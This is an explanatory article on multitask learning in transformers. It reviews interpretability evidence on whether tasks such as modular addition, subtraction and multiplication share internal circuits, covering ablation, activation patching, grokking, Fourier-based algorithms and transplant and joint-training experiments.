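# Multitask learning in transformers: shared circuits or separate skills

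## What it means for two tasks to share a circuit

Multitask learning means training one machine-learning model on several tasks at once. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models, may respond to this training by building one internal mechanism that serves several tasks, or a separate mechanism for each. A network that adds and subtracts correctly could be using one procedure or two, and its answers alone don't show which. Researchers therefore examine the network's internals, mostly on arithmetic and other algorithmic tasks, where they know the right computation and can recognise it if they find it.

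In a long dispute about what neural networks learn, some critics hold that a language model learns each skill as a separate pattern of stimulus and response, with no computation common to related skills. If this isolated-skills claim is true, a network's skills at addition and subtraction have nothing in common except that the same weights store both.

### How information moves through a transformer

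A transformer works on tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or, in many arithmetic tasks, whole numbers. It first turns each token into an embedding, a vector that represents the token. The input "3 + 4 =" has four tokens, so it becomes four vectors, one at each position.

A stack of layers then updates these vectors. In each layer, attention heads first move information between positions. A head compares one position with the positions before it, gives each of them a weight, and brings in a weighted mix of their information. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer then works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function such as setting negative values to zero, and compresses the result. In "3 + 4 =", the heads can carry the 3, the plus sign and the 4 to the position of the equals sign, where MLP layers can combine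 them into a high score for the token 7.

Neither heads nor MLP layers overwrite the vector they work on. Each adds its output to a running total, which the field calls the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write the total after layer L as

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k)$$

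where h₀ is the embedding, Attnₖ is the combined output of the heads in layer k, and MLPₖ is the output of that layer's MLP. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) Because the result is a sum, a researcher can take out one term and see what changes, although the later terms shift too, since later layers work on the altered total.

A circuit is the set of heads and neurons, and the connections between them, that carries out one computation in a network. Most studies describe circuits in coarser units, whole heads and whole MLP layers, which they call components. The choice of unit affects whether two tasks appear to share a circuit, because one MLP layer holds thousands of neurons and the tasks can depend on different neurons within it. Single neurons are imperfect units too. Barez and colleagues explain that many of them respond to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human observer.

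### Joint training, ablation and activation patching

A small experiment in *Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks* (Li and McClelland, 2022) illustrates the first two of these methods. Li and McClelland gave a transformer lists of items, each with a shape, a colour and a texture, and trained it to return the items in a particular order. The six tasks were to copy the list, reverse it, group the items by shape, group them by colour, sort them by all three features with shape first, and sort them by all three with colour first. They trained the network either on a single task or jointly on all six, in which case a token at the start marked which task applied.

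One layer with a single head was enough to learn copying or reversing. Sorting took two layers with one head each, and that network placed over 99 per cent of items correctly even in lists longer than any it had trained on. A network with the same layers and heads could not learn the six tasks together, averaging about 83 per cent on longer lists, while a network with two heads in each layer averaged 97 per cent.

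Ablation means removing a component's output, or replacing it with its average over many inputs, and then measuring which tasks the model performs worse on. Li and McClelland switched off the heads one at a time in their best joint network, which had five heads for its six tasks. Removing one head usually lowered accuracy on several tasks. One head looked redundant. Without it, accuracy barely changed on any task when the researchers gave the network the correct list so far, and accuracy rose when the network had to continue from its own earlier output.

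Activation patching is more selective than ablation, which removes everything a component does. It copies an internal activation from one run of the model into another to test what that activation causes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the first prompt and saves the activations, then runs the second and overwrites one component's activation with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. Both prompts are in English and ask for a place, so the comparison leaves out components that deal only with the language or the kind of question. A researcher can also patch across tasks, for example by copying the activation for a number from a subtraction into an addition. If the model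 then answers as though that number had been in the addition, the two tasks represent the number in the same way at that point.

Ablation and patching can disagree because ablation tests whether a component is necessary, while patching a correct activation into a run that would otherwise fail tests whether it is sufficient. If either of two heads can produce the answer alone, removing one has no apparent effect, but patching shows that each suffices. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that this can occur in an idealised model where every single patch flips the decision and no single ablation does. It happens in real models too. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that become active when researchers disable the usual ones, and they cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70 per cent of the loss. An ablation that leaves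 a second task unharmed is therefore weak evidence that the task does not use the component. Results also depend on what the researcher removes, at which token positions, and what replaces it, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains in detail.

### Three versions of the isolated-skills claim

Roitblat's *Language Models are not Intelligence Models* states the claim loosely, calling large language models "stimulus-response machines" that guess the next token from the tokens before it. He accepts that each layer summarises the one below, which leaves open how much those summaries contribute and whether different skills use the same ones. Three other versions of the claim are more precise, but they answer these questions differently, and not all are meant as claims about isolation.

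The most literal version treats the network as a lookup table, which stores an output for each input and retrieves answers without computing them. *Representation in large language models* (2025) traces this view to the cognitive scientists Gallistel and King, who wrote in 2009, before transformers existed, that experience rewires neural machines "to implement a new look-up table". Kambhampati, a critic of today's models, holds a looser version of this view in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024). He describes what language models do as "universal approximate retrieval". He says they reconstruct text word by word instead of indexing and fetching records as a database does, and cannot guarantee to reproduce even something they have memorized. His evidence comes from planning puzzles. GPT-4 solved about 30 per cent of the problems in a standard domain of stacked blocks. When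 his group renamed the actions and objects without changing the logic, its performance collapsed, while ordinary planning programs had no trouble. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current models, but changing the surface of a problem while keeping its structure is still a good test.

In a second version, the network holds many narrow heuristics. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, conclude from four language models that arithmetic rests on neither a robust algorithm nor memorized answers. Individual neurons apply simple rules, and the sum of their effects determines the answer. For 226 − 68, one neuron raises the score of every result between 150 and 180, other neurons respond to other patterns in the numbers, and 158 gets the highest total score. Unlike a memorized answer, such a rule also applies to problems that never appeared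 in training. It would be an isolated skill only if each task had its own rules.

In the third version, a network learns discrete skills one by one. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that a model's knowledge comes in indivisible modules, which they call quanta. A network has either learned a quantum or has not, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. The theory is meant to explain why larger models do better, and it allows sharing, since a quantum may be a whole algorithm that two tasks both use. The paper reports that most tokens in natural text seem to benefit from several quanta. Tasks would be isolated only if each needed its own quanta. The theory is often used as if each did, and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that it typically treats skills as independent contributions and leaves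 their dependencies largely unexplored. Later work has loosened this assumption. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps the discrete skills but changes the account of how quickly a network learns each one, and *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) points to research in which broad training supplies the prerequisites for a narrower skill, so that skill is not fully isolated.

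### Four things that two tasks can share

Much of the disagreement over shared circuits comes from confusing four things that two tasks can share: input representations, components, algorithms, and behaviour.

Tasks in a transformer share representations almost automatically, since the token 7 has the same embedding whatever the task. If training has arranged the number embeddings by size, one MLP layer could use that arrangement to decide whether a number exceeds 50, and a different MLP layer could use it to double the number. The two tasks would then depend on the same representation without having any component in common.

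A model can use the same components for two tasks but run different algorithms on them. In the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, addition, subtraction, multiplication and division use one circuit of heads and MLP layers, yet roughly 45 per cent of the neurons important for each operation matter only for that operation. Shared activity in heads can also be misleading. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found heads in GPT-2 Medium, an older OpenAI language model, that are active in two language tasks but help in only one of them.

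Two tasks that share an algorithm don't necessarily share behaviour, which here means transfer, a gain or loss on one task caused by training on the other. For example, a network could use the same steps to add numbers written in digits and numbers written in letters that stand for digits, working column by column and carrying where needed. But it could use a separate set of neurons for each. More training on digits would then adjust only the digit neurons, so addition with letters would not improve.

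These kinds of sharing can't be ranked so that each implies the ones below it, because transfer can also appear where the algorithms differ. For example, training a network to compare numbers may order its embeddings by size, which may help it learn addition sooner, whatever method it then uses to add. Two tasks share a circuit in the full sense when the same components carry out the same steps for both, and no single measurement establishes that.

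### What each version predicts

Correct answers alone cannot show whether two tasks share a circuit. *Representation in large language models* points out that a lookup table can reproduce any finite function, so a network that passes a finite test might in principle be a table. Shared and separate circuits differ in what breaks when researchers damage the network, how training on one task affects performance on the other, and how large a network must be to learn both.

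| Account | Ablation | Transfer | Size needed for joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Scattered answers fail, in no pattern that follows the steps of a calculation | None, or a loss when storage runs short | Grows with the number of stored answers |
| Narrow heuristics, separate for each task | Problems that fit the removed rule fail; the rest of the task survives | None beyond what better embeddings bring | Grows with the number of rules |
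| Discrete skills, separate for each task | One task fails entirely; the others survive | None | The sum of what the tasks need singly |
| Shared circuit | Related tasks fail together, at the same step | A gain, including on problems unseen in training | Less than that sum |

The ablation column needs a control. Under any of the four accounts, even a lookup table, the model needs the operands as input, so removing a head that carries them to the final position would ruin every task. Joint failure counts in favour of a shared circuit only if unrelated tasks survive the same ablation, or if the errors point to a particular step, such as a dropped carry in both addition and subtraction. The heuristics account makes the most distinctive prediction, which is that an ablation can harm some problems within a task and not others. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by removing the neurons behind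 one rule and comparing accuracy on problems that fit the rule with accuracy on problems that do not.

The looser views make less definite predictions about transfer than the table suggests. Training on one task could improve another through approximate retrieval, in Kambhampati's sense, if the tasks are worded similarly, or through shared heuristics on the problems those heuristics cover. Under both accounts, the gain should fade as problems become less like the training examples, for instance by using new names or longer numbers, so a gain that persists on such problems is much harder for them to explain.

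Model size gives the most nearly quantitative test of whether a model looks up its answers in a stored table. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-type models store about 3.6 bits per parameter, based on training them on random data, which offers nothing to generalize from. A table giving the last two digits of the sum of any two numbers below 100 would have 10,000 entries. Each entry is one of 100 possible answers and takes about 6.6 bits, so the table would need about 66,000 bits, or around 18,000 parameters. A second table for subtraction would need another 18,000. These parameter counts are rough, since the smallest model in the study had half a million parameters. The study also doesn't support the lookup view in general, because its models began to generalize once their memorization capacity was full.

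Michaud and colleagues reason that if each discrete skill takes C parameters, a network of N parameters learns about N/C skills, so two tasks that each need a separate skill take 2C parameters. They demonstrated the pattern on 500 artificial tasks, each of which was to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a string is odd or even. The three bits were chosen at random for each task, so the tasks had little to share. Wider networks (with one hidden layer, not transformers) learned more of the tasks, roughly in order of how often each appeared in training.

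If two tasks share a circuit, a jointly trained network should need fewer parameters than the two single-task networks combined, and perhaps hardly more than the harder task needs alone. Li and McClelland's list-sorting experiment does not test this, even though six tasks took more heads than one, because they held the number of parameters fixed when they compared arrangements of heads. Their result concerns how a network divides its attention. The heuristics account is the hardest to test by size, because nobody can say in advance how many rules a task requires.

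## How a transformer computes modular addition, and what other operations could reuse

Researchers have reverse-engineered transformers most completely on modular addition, in which numbers run from 0 to p − 1 and wrap around at the modulus p, as hours do on a clock. If p is 7, then 5 + 4 = 2. With p = 113, a common choice, there are 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, few enough to test a network on every one. Because the steps are clear, researchers can work out which ones subtraction and multiplication could reuse.

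### Grokking

Researchers usually train a network on less than a third of the sums and test it on the rest. The network soon memorizes its training examples but fails on the others. Thousands of steps later, its accuracy on the unseen sums rises steeply to nearly 100 per cent. Power and colleagues first described this delay in 2022, in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic and similar tasks, and called it grokking.

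Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that the change inside the network is much more gradual than the jump in accuracy. They trained a transformer with one layer, four heads and 512 MLP neurons on 30 per cent of the sums modulo 113. They worked out the algorithm in the finished network, then deleted its contribution to the output scores at earlier points in training. For the first 1,400 or so passes through the training data, the deletion did little harm, so the network was relying on memorized answers. Over the next 8,000 passes it did more and more harm, even on the training examples, although performance on unseen sums hardly changed. Accuracy on unseen sums jumped between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, well after the general circuit had formed, as the network lost its memorized answers.

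Weight decay, a training penalty that shrinks all weights, seems to drive the change. The general circuit fits the training examples with smaller weights than memorization does, so the penalty keeps pushing the network towards it after training errors have almost disappeared. In 2023, Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a general one. This account also correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that had generalized goes back to memorizing, according to the survey by Barez and colleagues. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularization, though later studies found cases of grokking without any.

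The delay also depends on scarce training data. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains on only 20 per cent of the sums modulo 97, and notes that networks trained on larger shares generalize without the delay. Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same algorithm whatever share of the sums they used. The circuit can therefore form without grokking, although grokking is a convenient way to watch it form.

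### Adding numbers as angles

The network places the numbers on a circle and adds them by rotation. For a frequency k, a whole number between 1 and (p − 1)/2, the number a gets the angle 2πka/p. With k = 1, the numbers are in their usual order, like the hours on a clock face. With k = 2, consecutive numbers are twice as far apart, so their order around the circle changes.

The embedding does not hold the angle itself. It holds the angle's cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle. Writing w for 2πk/p, the attention heads and the MLP layer combine the coordinates of a and b using the standard identities for adding angles:

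$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The output layer then gives every candidate answer c a score:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The score is 1 when c is the right answer and lower otherwise. This last step is easy for a network because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each candidate c and can serve as weights. The earlier step is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Attention can help because a head multiplies the information it moves by a weight that can also depend on the input.

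Take 5 + 4 with p = 7 and k = 1, so that each step around the circle is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The 5 sits at 257.1 degrees, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. The 4 sits at 205.7 degrees, with cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43), which is about −0.22, and the second gives (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43), about 0.97. These are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, two steps round the circle, where the 2 sits. The scores of all seven candidates are:

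| Candidate c | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

A single frequency gives the right answer the highest score, but the neighbouring answers 1 and 3 come close. With p = 113, the neighbours would score 0.998, which leaves almost no margin for error. Different wrong answers come close at other frequencies, so adding up several frequencies separates the right answer from the rest. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) prove that the number of frequencies a network needs for a reasonable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They also found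 this growth in trained networks, for both prime and composite moduli.

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and 433 of its 512 neurons each closely followed just one of them. Ablation confirmed that the network relied on these frequencies. Removing any one of the five from the output scores made the network much worse, while removing everything else cut its loss, the measure of error that training minimizes, by 70 per cent. A lookup table can't explain the network's answers, because 70 per cent of the sums it answered were not in its training data.

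Researchers have since found the same structure in other networks. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) says that studies of modular addition consistently find the numbers arranged in a circle. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating diffusion model trained on sums in which pictures stand for the numbers.

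### A variant that averages the two points

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the algorithm above the "Clock" and found that some networks learn a different one, the "Pizza". It starts from the same circles but takes the midpoint between the points for a and b instead of multiplying their coordinates. For 5 and 4 modulo 7, the midpoint lies in the direction of 231.4 degrees. The MLP layer doubles that angle to 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, again the angle for 2.

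The drawback is that the midpoint moves closer to the centre as the two numbers move apart on the circle. The midpoint of 5 and 4 is 0.90 from the centre, but that of 5 and 1 is only 0.22, so the signal for 5 + 1 is much weaker. In symbols, each score carries an extra factor:

$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Several circles can make up for this, because two numbers that are far apart on one circle may be neighbours on another. Zhong and colleagues tested this in a network that computed sums modulo 59. They had fixed its attention weights, which made it learn the Pizza algorithm. With only one circle, the network got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and with three it got 91.4 per cent. A network using the Clock algorithm with three circles got every sum right. Some networks ran both algorithms side by side, so a network may use more than one circuit even for a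 single task.

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. In both, a neuron becomes active when the right answer belongs to a set of numbers that lie close together on that neuron's circle. Neurons with different frequencies have different sets, and only the right answer belongs to the sets of all the active neurons. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies, for example, that 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

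Whether two networks, or two tasks in one network, share an algorithm therefore depends on how abstractly the algorithm is described. An abstract description also makes an algorithm look more like a collection of heuristics. Each neuron in the modular addition network raises the scores of a set of answers, and the network outputs the answer with the highest total, much as in the language models that Nikankin and colleagues studied. In the modular addition network, however, a few frequencies determine these sets, which together give the right answer for every pair of numbers.

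### Subtraction changes one sign

Subtracting b means rotating backwards, and the identities need only small changes:

$$\cos(w(a-b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) + \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a-b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) - \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Both follow from the addition formulas by replacing sin(wb) with −sin(wb). This reflects b across the horizontal axis of the circle, to the position of −b. For 5 − 4 modulo 7, the reflection moves the 4 from 205.7 degrees to 154.3 degrees, the position of 3, and 5 + 3 = 8, which is 1 modulo 7. The rest of the computation, including the number embeddings and the scoring of the candidates, can stay the same.

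To subtract, the network must reflect the second number, not the first, because 4 − 5 is 6 modulo 7, while 5 − 4 is 1. Addition doesn't have this problem because the order of the numbers doesn't matter. In Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, which covers all three operations, the networks have position embeddings, learned vectors that mark each token's position and so distinguish (a, b) from (b, a). Without them, a one-layer network that reads its answer at the equals sign would receive the same information for both orders. A network that both adds and subtracts also needs a switch so that it reflects the number only after a minus sign.

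Networks trained on subtraction partly match this account. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) analysed 20 networks that had learned only subtraction modulo 113, in two invented notations. Removing the frequencies a network relied on reduced its accuracy by at least 96 percentage points in every case.

Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, compared separate addition and subtraction networks modulo 97. The embeddings were similar, each with a few strong frequencies, but the weights from the MLP neurons to the output scores differed, with the subtraction network favouring cosines over sines. The identities don't explain this difference, because a network that has the angle of a − b can score the candidates exactly as it would for a sum. Furuta and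 colleagues suggest that the two networks may run quite different algorithms, though they did not work out the exact steps for subtraction.

### Multiplication becomes addition of logarithms

Ordinary logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and a version of them works in arithmetic modulo a prime p. It relies on a generator, a number g whose powers modulo p include every number from 1 to p − 1. For example, 3 is a generator for p = 7 because its powers from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 modulo 7, after which they repeat. The discrete logarithm of a number is the exponent of g that produces it. In this example, the discrete logarithm of 6 is 3 because 3³ = 27, which is 6 modulo 7.

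To multiply 5 by 6, add their logarithms: 5 + 3 = 8. The powers repeat after six steps, so 8 counts as 2, and 3² = 9, which is 2 modulo 7. Direct multiplication agrees, since 30 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7. A network could carry out the addition in the middle with the Clock algorithm, provided that its embeddings arranged the numbers by logarithm and not by size:

| Number | Angle for addition (steps of 51.4°) | Discrete logarithm | Angle for multiplication (steps of 60°) |
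|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | none | none |
| 1 | 51.4° | 0 | 0° |
| 2 | 102.9° | 2 | 120° |
| 3 | 154.3° | 1 | 60° |
| 4 | 205.7° | 4 | 240° |
| 5 | 257.1° | 5 | 300° |
| 6 | 308.6° | 3 | 180° |

On the multiplication circle, 5 is at 300 degrees and 6 is at 180 degrees. Their angles add up to 480 degrees, which is a full turn plus 120 degrees, the position of 2.

Until recently, the evidence seemed to show that networks multiplied in some other way. Furuta and colleagues found that their multiplication network appeared to use all frequencies about equally, rather than a small set. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, attributes this to the order in which researchers had listed the numbers. A wave that is regular in the logarithm looks like noise when the numbers are listed by size.

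Nguyen trained a transformer to multiply modulo 113, with the same design and training settings that Nanda and colleagues had used for addition. After sorting the numbers by discrete logarithm, Nguyen found four main frequencies (2, 8, 47 and 56). Of the 512 MLP neurons, 496 had more than 85 per cent of their activity at a single frequency, but none did when the numbers were in their usual order. In follow-up runs on ten primes from 59 to 113, the networks used between four and seven frequencies.

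These results are good evidence that the network uses logarithms, but weaker than the evidence Nanda and colleagues gave for addition. Nguyen reports no ablations, so nobody has yet shown that damaging those four frequencies ruins the answers. The pattern appeared in about 80 per cent of the runs with different random starting weights, and the remaining runs are unexplained. The network also never had to multiply by zero, which has no logarithm, so a network that learns the full multiplication table needs an extra rule for zero.

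The problem of missing logarithms grows when the modulus is not prime. Modulo 15, for example, 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 are both 12, so multiplying by 3 cannot be undone. Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, trained a transformer on the complete multiplication table modulo 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11. Its embeddings grouped the numbers by the factors they share with 165. Once the researchers had put the numbers within each of the larger groups in a suitable order, a few frequencies again accounted for most of the arrangement. Some groups appeared to reuse one another's frequencies, which would be sharing within a single operation. A scoring formula based on these groups explained between 71 and 99 per cent of the variation in the output scores, depending on the group. Chen and colleagues stress that their evidence is only correlational.

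### What the three operations could share

Putting the formulas side by side shows where the operations agree:

| Operation | Angle of the number a | What happens to the two angles | Period | Does order matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 2πka/p | The network adds them | p | No |
| Subtraction | 2πka/p | The network subtracts one from the other | p | Yes |
| Multiplication | 2πk × (logarithm of a)/(p − 1) | The network adds them | p − 1 | No |

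Addition and subtraction can use the same number embeddings, and even the same heads, neurons and output weights, as long as some part of the network negates the second number when it follows a minus sign. The two operations would then share almost the whole circuit.

Addition and multiplication could in principle use the same neurons to combine angles, because the identities for adding angles hold whatever the period. The period affects only the embeddings, which give each number its angle, and the output weights, which turn an angle back into a number, so multiplication needs its own version of each. Both sets of embeddings would fit in these networks. Each frequency takes up two dimensions of the embedding, one for the cosine and one for the sine, so five frequencies for addition and four for multiplication would occupy at most 18 of the 128 dimensions.

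Ablating one component can make two skills look separate even when they share another. If a network used the same neurons for addition and multiplication, removing one of addition's frequencies from the embeddings would hurt addition and barely affect multiplication, while removing the neurons would hurt both. For addition and subtraction with shared embeddings, either ablation would hurt both tasks.

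A trained network may not reuse these parts, even though the mathematics allows it. It could learn the Clock for one operation and the Pizza for another. It could also use the same algorithm for addition and subtraction but at different frequencies, since no frequency is better than the others when p is prime. The two tasks would then have separate circles and perhaps separate neurons. The formulas also don't settle which operation is most similar to addition, because subtraction has the same embeddings, while multiplication shares the property that the order of the inputs doesn't matter. Furuta and colleagues tested such questions by transplanting parts of one trained network into another and by training one network on several operations at once.

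## What happens when one network learns several modular operations together

Furuta and colleagues used transplants to test whether two operations could use the same part of a network. They also trained networks on operations jointly, which shows what a network does when it can share parts between operations but doesn't have to.

The networks had one layer and learned operations modulo 97. The input was three tokens (the first number, the operator and the second number), and the network gave its answer at the position of the second number. Except in experiments that varied the amount of data, the networks trained on 30 per cent of the number pairs for up to 300,000 steps, with three random seeds.

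### Moving trained parts from one operation to another

Furuta and colleagues trained a network on one operation until it generalized. They then froze either its number embeddings or its body (the attention heads and the MLP layer) and trained the remaining weights from scratch on a different operation. If the frozen part suits the new operation, the network should generalize sooner than one trained entirely from scratch.

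| Source of the frozen part | Operations its embeddings speed up | Operations its body speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
| Subtraction | Addition | None, not even subtraction |
| Multiplication | Neither addition nor subtraction | Addition |

The embedding results match the formulas, in which only addition and subtraction can share embeddings. Multiplication embeddings hindered addition and subtraction, and vice versa. In some of these combinations, the network did poorly even when trained on 90 per cent of the pairs.

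Embeddings from the wrong operation were worse than random ones. With frozen random embeddings, the networks still learned all three operations. This is probably because 97 random vectors in 128 dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, so the next layer can map them onto any circle the operation requires. Addition embeddings concentrate on a few frequencies and so occupy only a few dimensions, and no linear step can recover the order of the logarithms from them.

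The exchange of bodies between addition and multiplication also fits the formulas. For these two operations, the formulas differ only in the embeddings and the output weights, which were the parts left free to train. Furuta and colleagues, writing before Nguyen found the logarithms, attributed the exchange to the fact that neither operation depends on the order of its inputs. The result shows that a body trained on addition can multiply, but not that a network learning both operations would use one body for both.

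Subtraction is harder to interpret. The body trained on subtraction helped with none of the three operations, and the bodies trained on the other two did not help with subtraction. Furuta and colleagues suggest that subtraction uses a different algorithm, partly because of these failures. But even for subtraction itself, training did not find new weights that worked with the subtraction body, although the original embeddings and output weights would have worked. The test therefore measures whether training can fit new weights around a frozen body, and a failure is weak evidence that two algorithms differ.

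The order of the inputs doesn't fully explain the results either, though an addition body might fail at subtraction partly because it treats its two inputs alike and so doesn't distinguish the number to negate. The frozen addition body learned 2a − b, which also depends on the order, from 30 per cent of the pairs. The frozen subtraction body learned (a + b)² + a + b, which doesn't depend on the order, from the same share.

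When Furuta and colleagues kept only the strongest frequencies in the output scores, the addition network's loss fell by half from an already tiny value, but the subtraction network's loss rose from about 0.0000001 to 0.71. Guessing evenly among the 97 answers would give a loss of about 4.6. The subtraction network evidently used weaker signals spread over many frequencies, which might be hard to reproduce with new embeddings.

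### Transplants into more complex expressions

Transplants worked best for expressions close to the original operation. A network trained from scratch needed half of the pairs to learn 2a + b, and with 30 per cent it got only 3.1 per cent of unseen answers right. With frozen addition embeddings, 30 per cent was enough. Learning ab + b, which equals (a + 1)b, also took half of the pairs from scratch, and 30 per cent was enough with the multiplication body.

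*Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation* (2024) extends this to three inputs.

In that paper, a network trained from scratch on x₁ + x₂ + x₃ with 10,000 training examples reached only 26 per cent accuracy. A network with embeddings from a two-number operation generalized after about 61,000 steps on average.

Most transplants did not help with expressions containing squares and cubes. Furuta and colleagues tried six frozen parts (embeddings and bodies from each of the three operations) on ten such expressions, 60 combinations in all. In 27 of them the network never generalized, whatever share of the pairs it trained on, although training from scratch succeeded on nine of the ten expressions. Only four combinations reduced the data needed. Two of these were for a² − b, where a network trained from scratch needed 40 per cent of the pairs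 and one with a frozen body from either addition or multiplication needed 30 per cent.

### Joint training on addition, subtraction and multiplication

A network that learns any one of the three operations alone generalizes from 30 per cent of its pairs. When Furuta and colleagues trained one network on all three, with 30 per cent of the pairs for each, it failed to generalize. With a larger share of the pairs, it learned all three. Each operation therefore needed more examples when trained with the others than when trained alone, whereas a shared circuit should reduce the number needed.

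Accuracy on multiplication rose more slowly than on the other two operations. Furuta and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the frequencies the operations need. The embeddings have ample room for both sets of circles, so the obstacle may be in the MLP layer or the training process.

The finished joint network had features of all three single-task networks. Its output scores for addition and subtraction followed the same pattern of frequencies, unlike those of networks trained separately. Joint training may push addition and subtraction towards a common solution that neither needs alone. However, the only evidence for this is the similarity in frequencies, which two different sets of neurons could also produce.

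Results are similarly mixed for ordinary arithmetic, without a modulus. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) compares separate and joint training on addition, subtraction, multiplication, sines and square roots. Joint training made multiplication and square roots much more accurate and subtraction slightly less so.

### Mixtures that help a harder task

Training on several modular expressions together did help networks learn some of them. The clearest example is a² + ab + b². A network trained on this expression alone needed 80 per cent of the pairs to learn it, and reached only 34 per cent accuracy with 30 per cent. Furuta and colleagues then trained a network on it together with a² + b² and (a + b)², using 30 per cent of the pairs for each, and the two easier tasks helped the network to generalize.

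The algebra suggests why. The hard expression is exactly the average of the two easy ones:

$$a^2 + ab + b^2 = \frac{(a^2 + b^2) + (a+b)^2}{2}$$

For a = 3 and b = 5, the easy expressions give 34 and 64, and the hard one gives their average, 49. Halving is always possible modulo 97, so a network with circuits for both easy tasks could solve the hard one by adding their results and halving the sum. Nobody has shown that the network does this. It might instead have benefited from embeddings that suit squares, which all three tasks need.

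Adding a + b to the training data also helped with ab + b. Training on (a + b)³ raised accuracy on a³ + ab and on a³ + ab² + b, but the benefit was smaller and the network did not fully generalize on either. Related tasks can therefore help each other even in a small network where the three basic operations interfere with each other.

### A shared trunk with separate output layers

Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, instead used a two-layer transformer that received only the two numbers, with no operator, and had a separate output layer for each task. All the tasks shared the rest of the network, which Xu calls the trunk. Some networks learned addition and multiplication modulo 97, and others learned a² + b² as well. Xu trained them on half of the pairs, with three random seeds at each of six strengths of weight decay.

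In the networks of Furuta and colleagues, the operator token specifies which answer to compute, so the same neurons can add on one input and multiply on another. Xu's network receives no operator token, so its trunk has to prepare every answer for every pair, and the vector it passes on must hold the sum and the product at the same time. The tasks must therefore separate to some extent near the output, however much they share earlier on.

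Xu's papers on these networks are single-author preprints, and several of their claims go further than their own tables.

All the networks trained with weight decay eventually learned all their tasks. None of those trained without it generalized, even in runs of up to 250,000 steps. Stronger weight decay also sped up learning. In networks trained on two tasks, addition took about 13,000 steps to learn at a weight decay of 1.0 and about 98,000 at 0.1.

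Joint training was slower here too. At a weight decay of 1.0, networks trained on a single task generalized in 2,000 to 3,700 steps, while those trained on addition and multiplication together took 9,700 to 16,100.

### The order in which the tasks are learned

Xu reports that multiplication generalizes first, then a² + b², then addition. The results for the three-task networks support this order only in part:

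| Weight decay | Steps until all three tasks generalized | Runs in the reported order | Runs with multiplication ahead of addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,900–30,500 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 0.5 | 25,000–27,000 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
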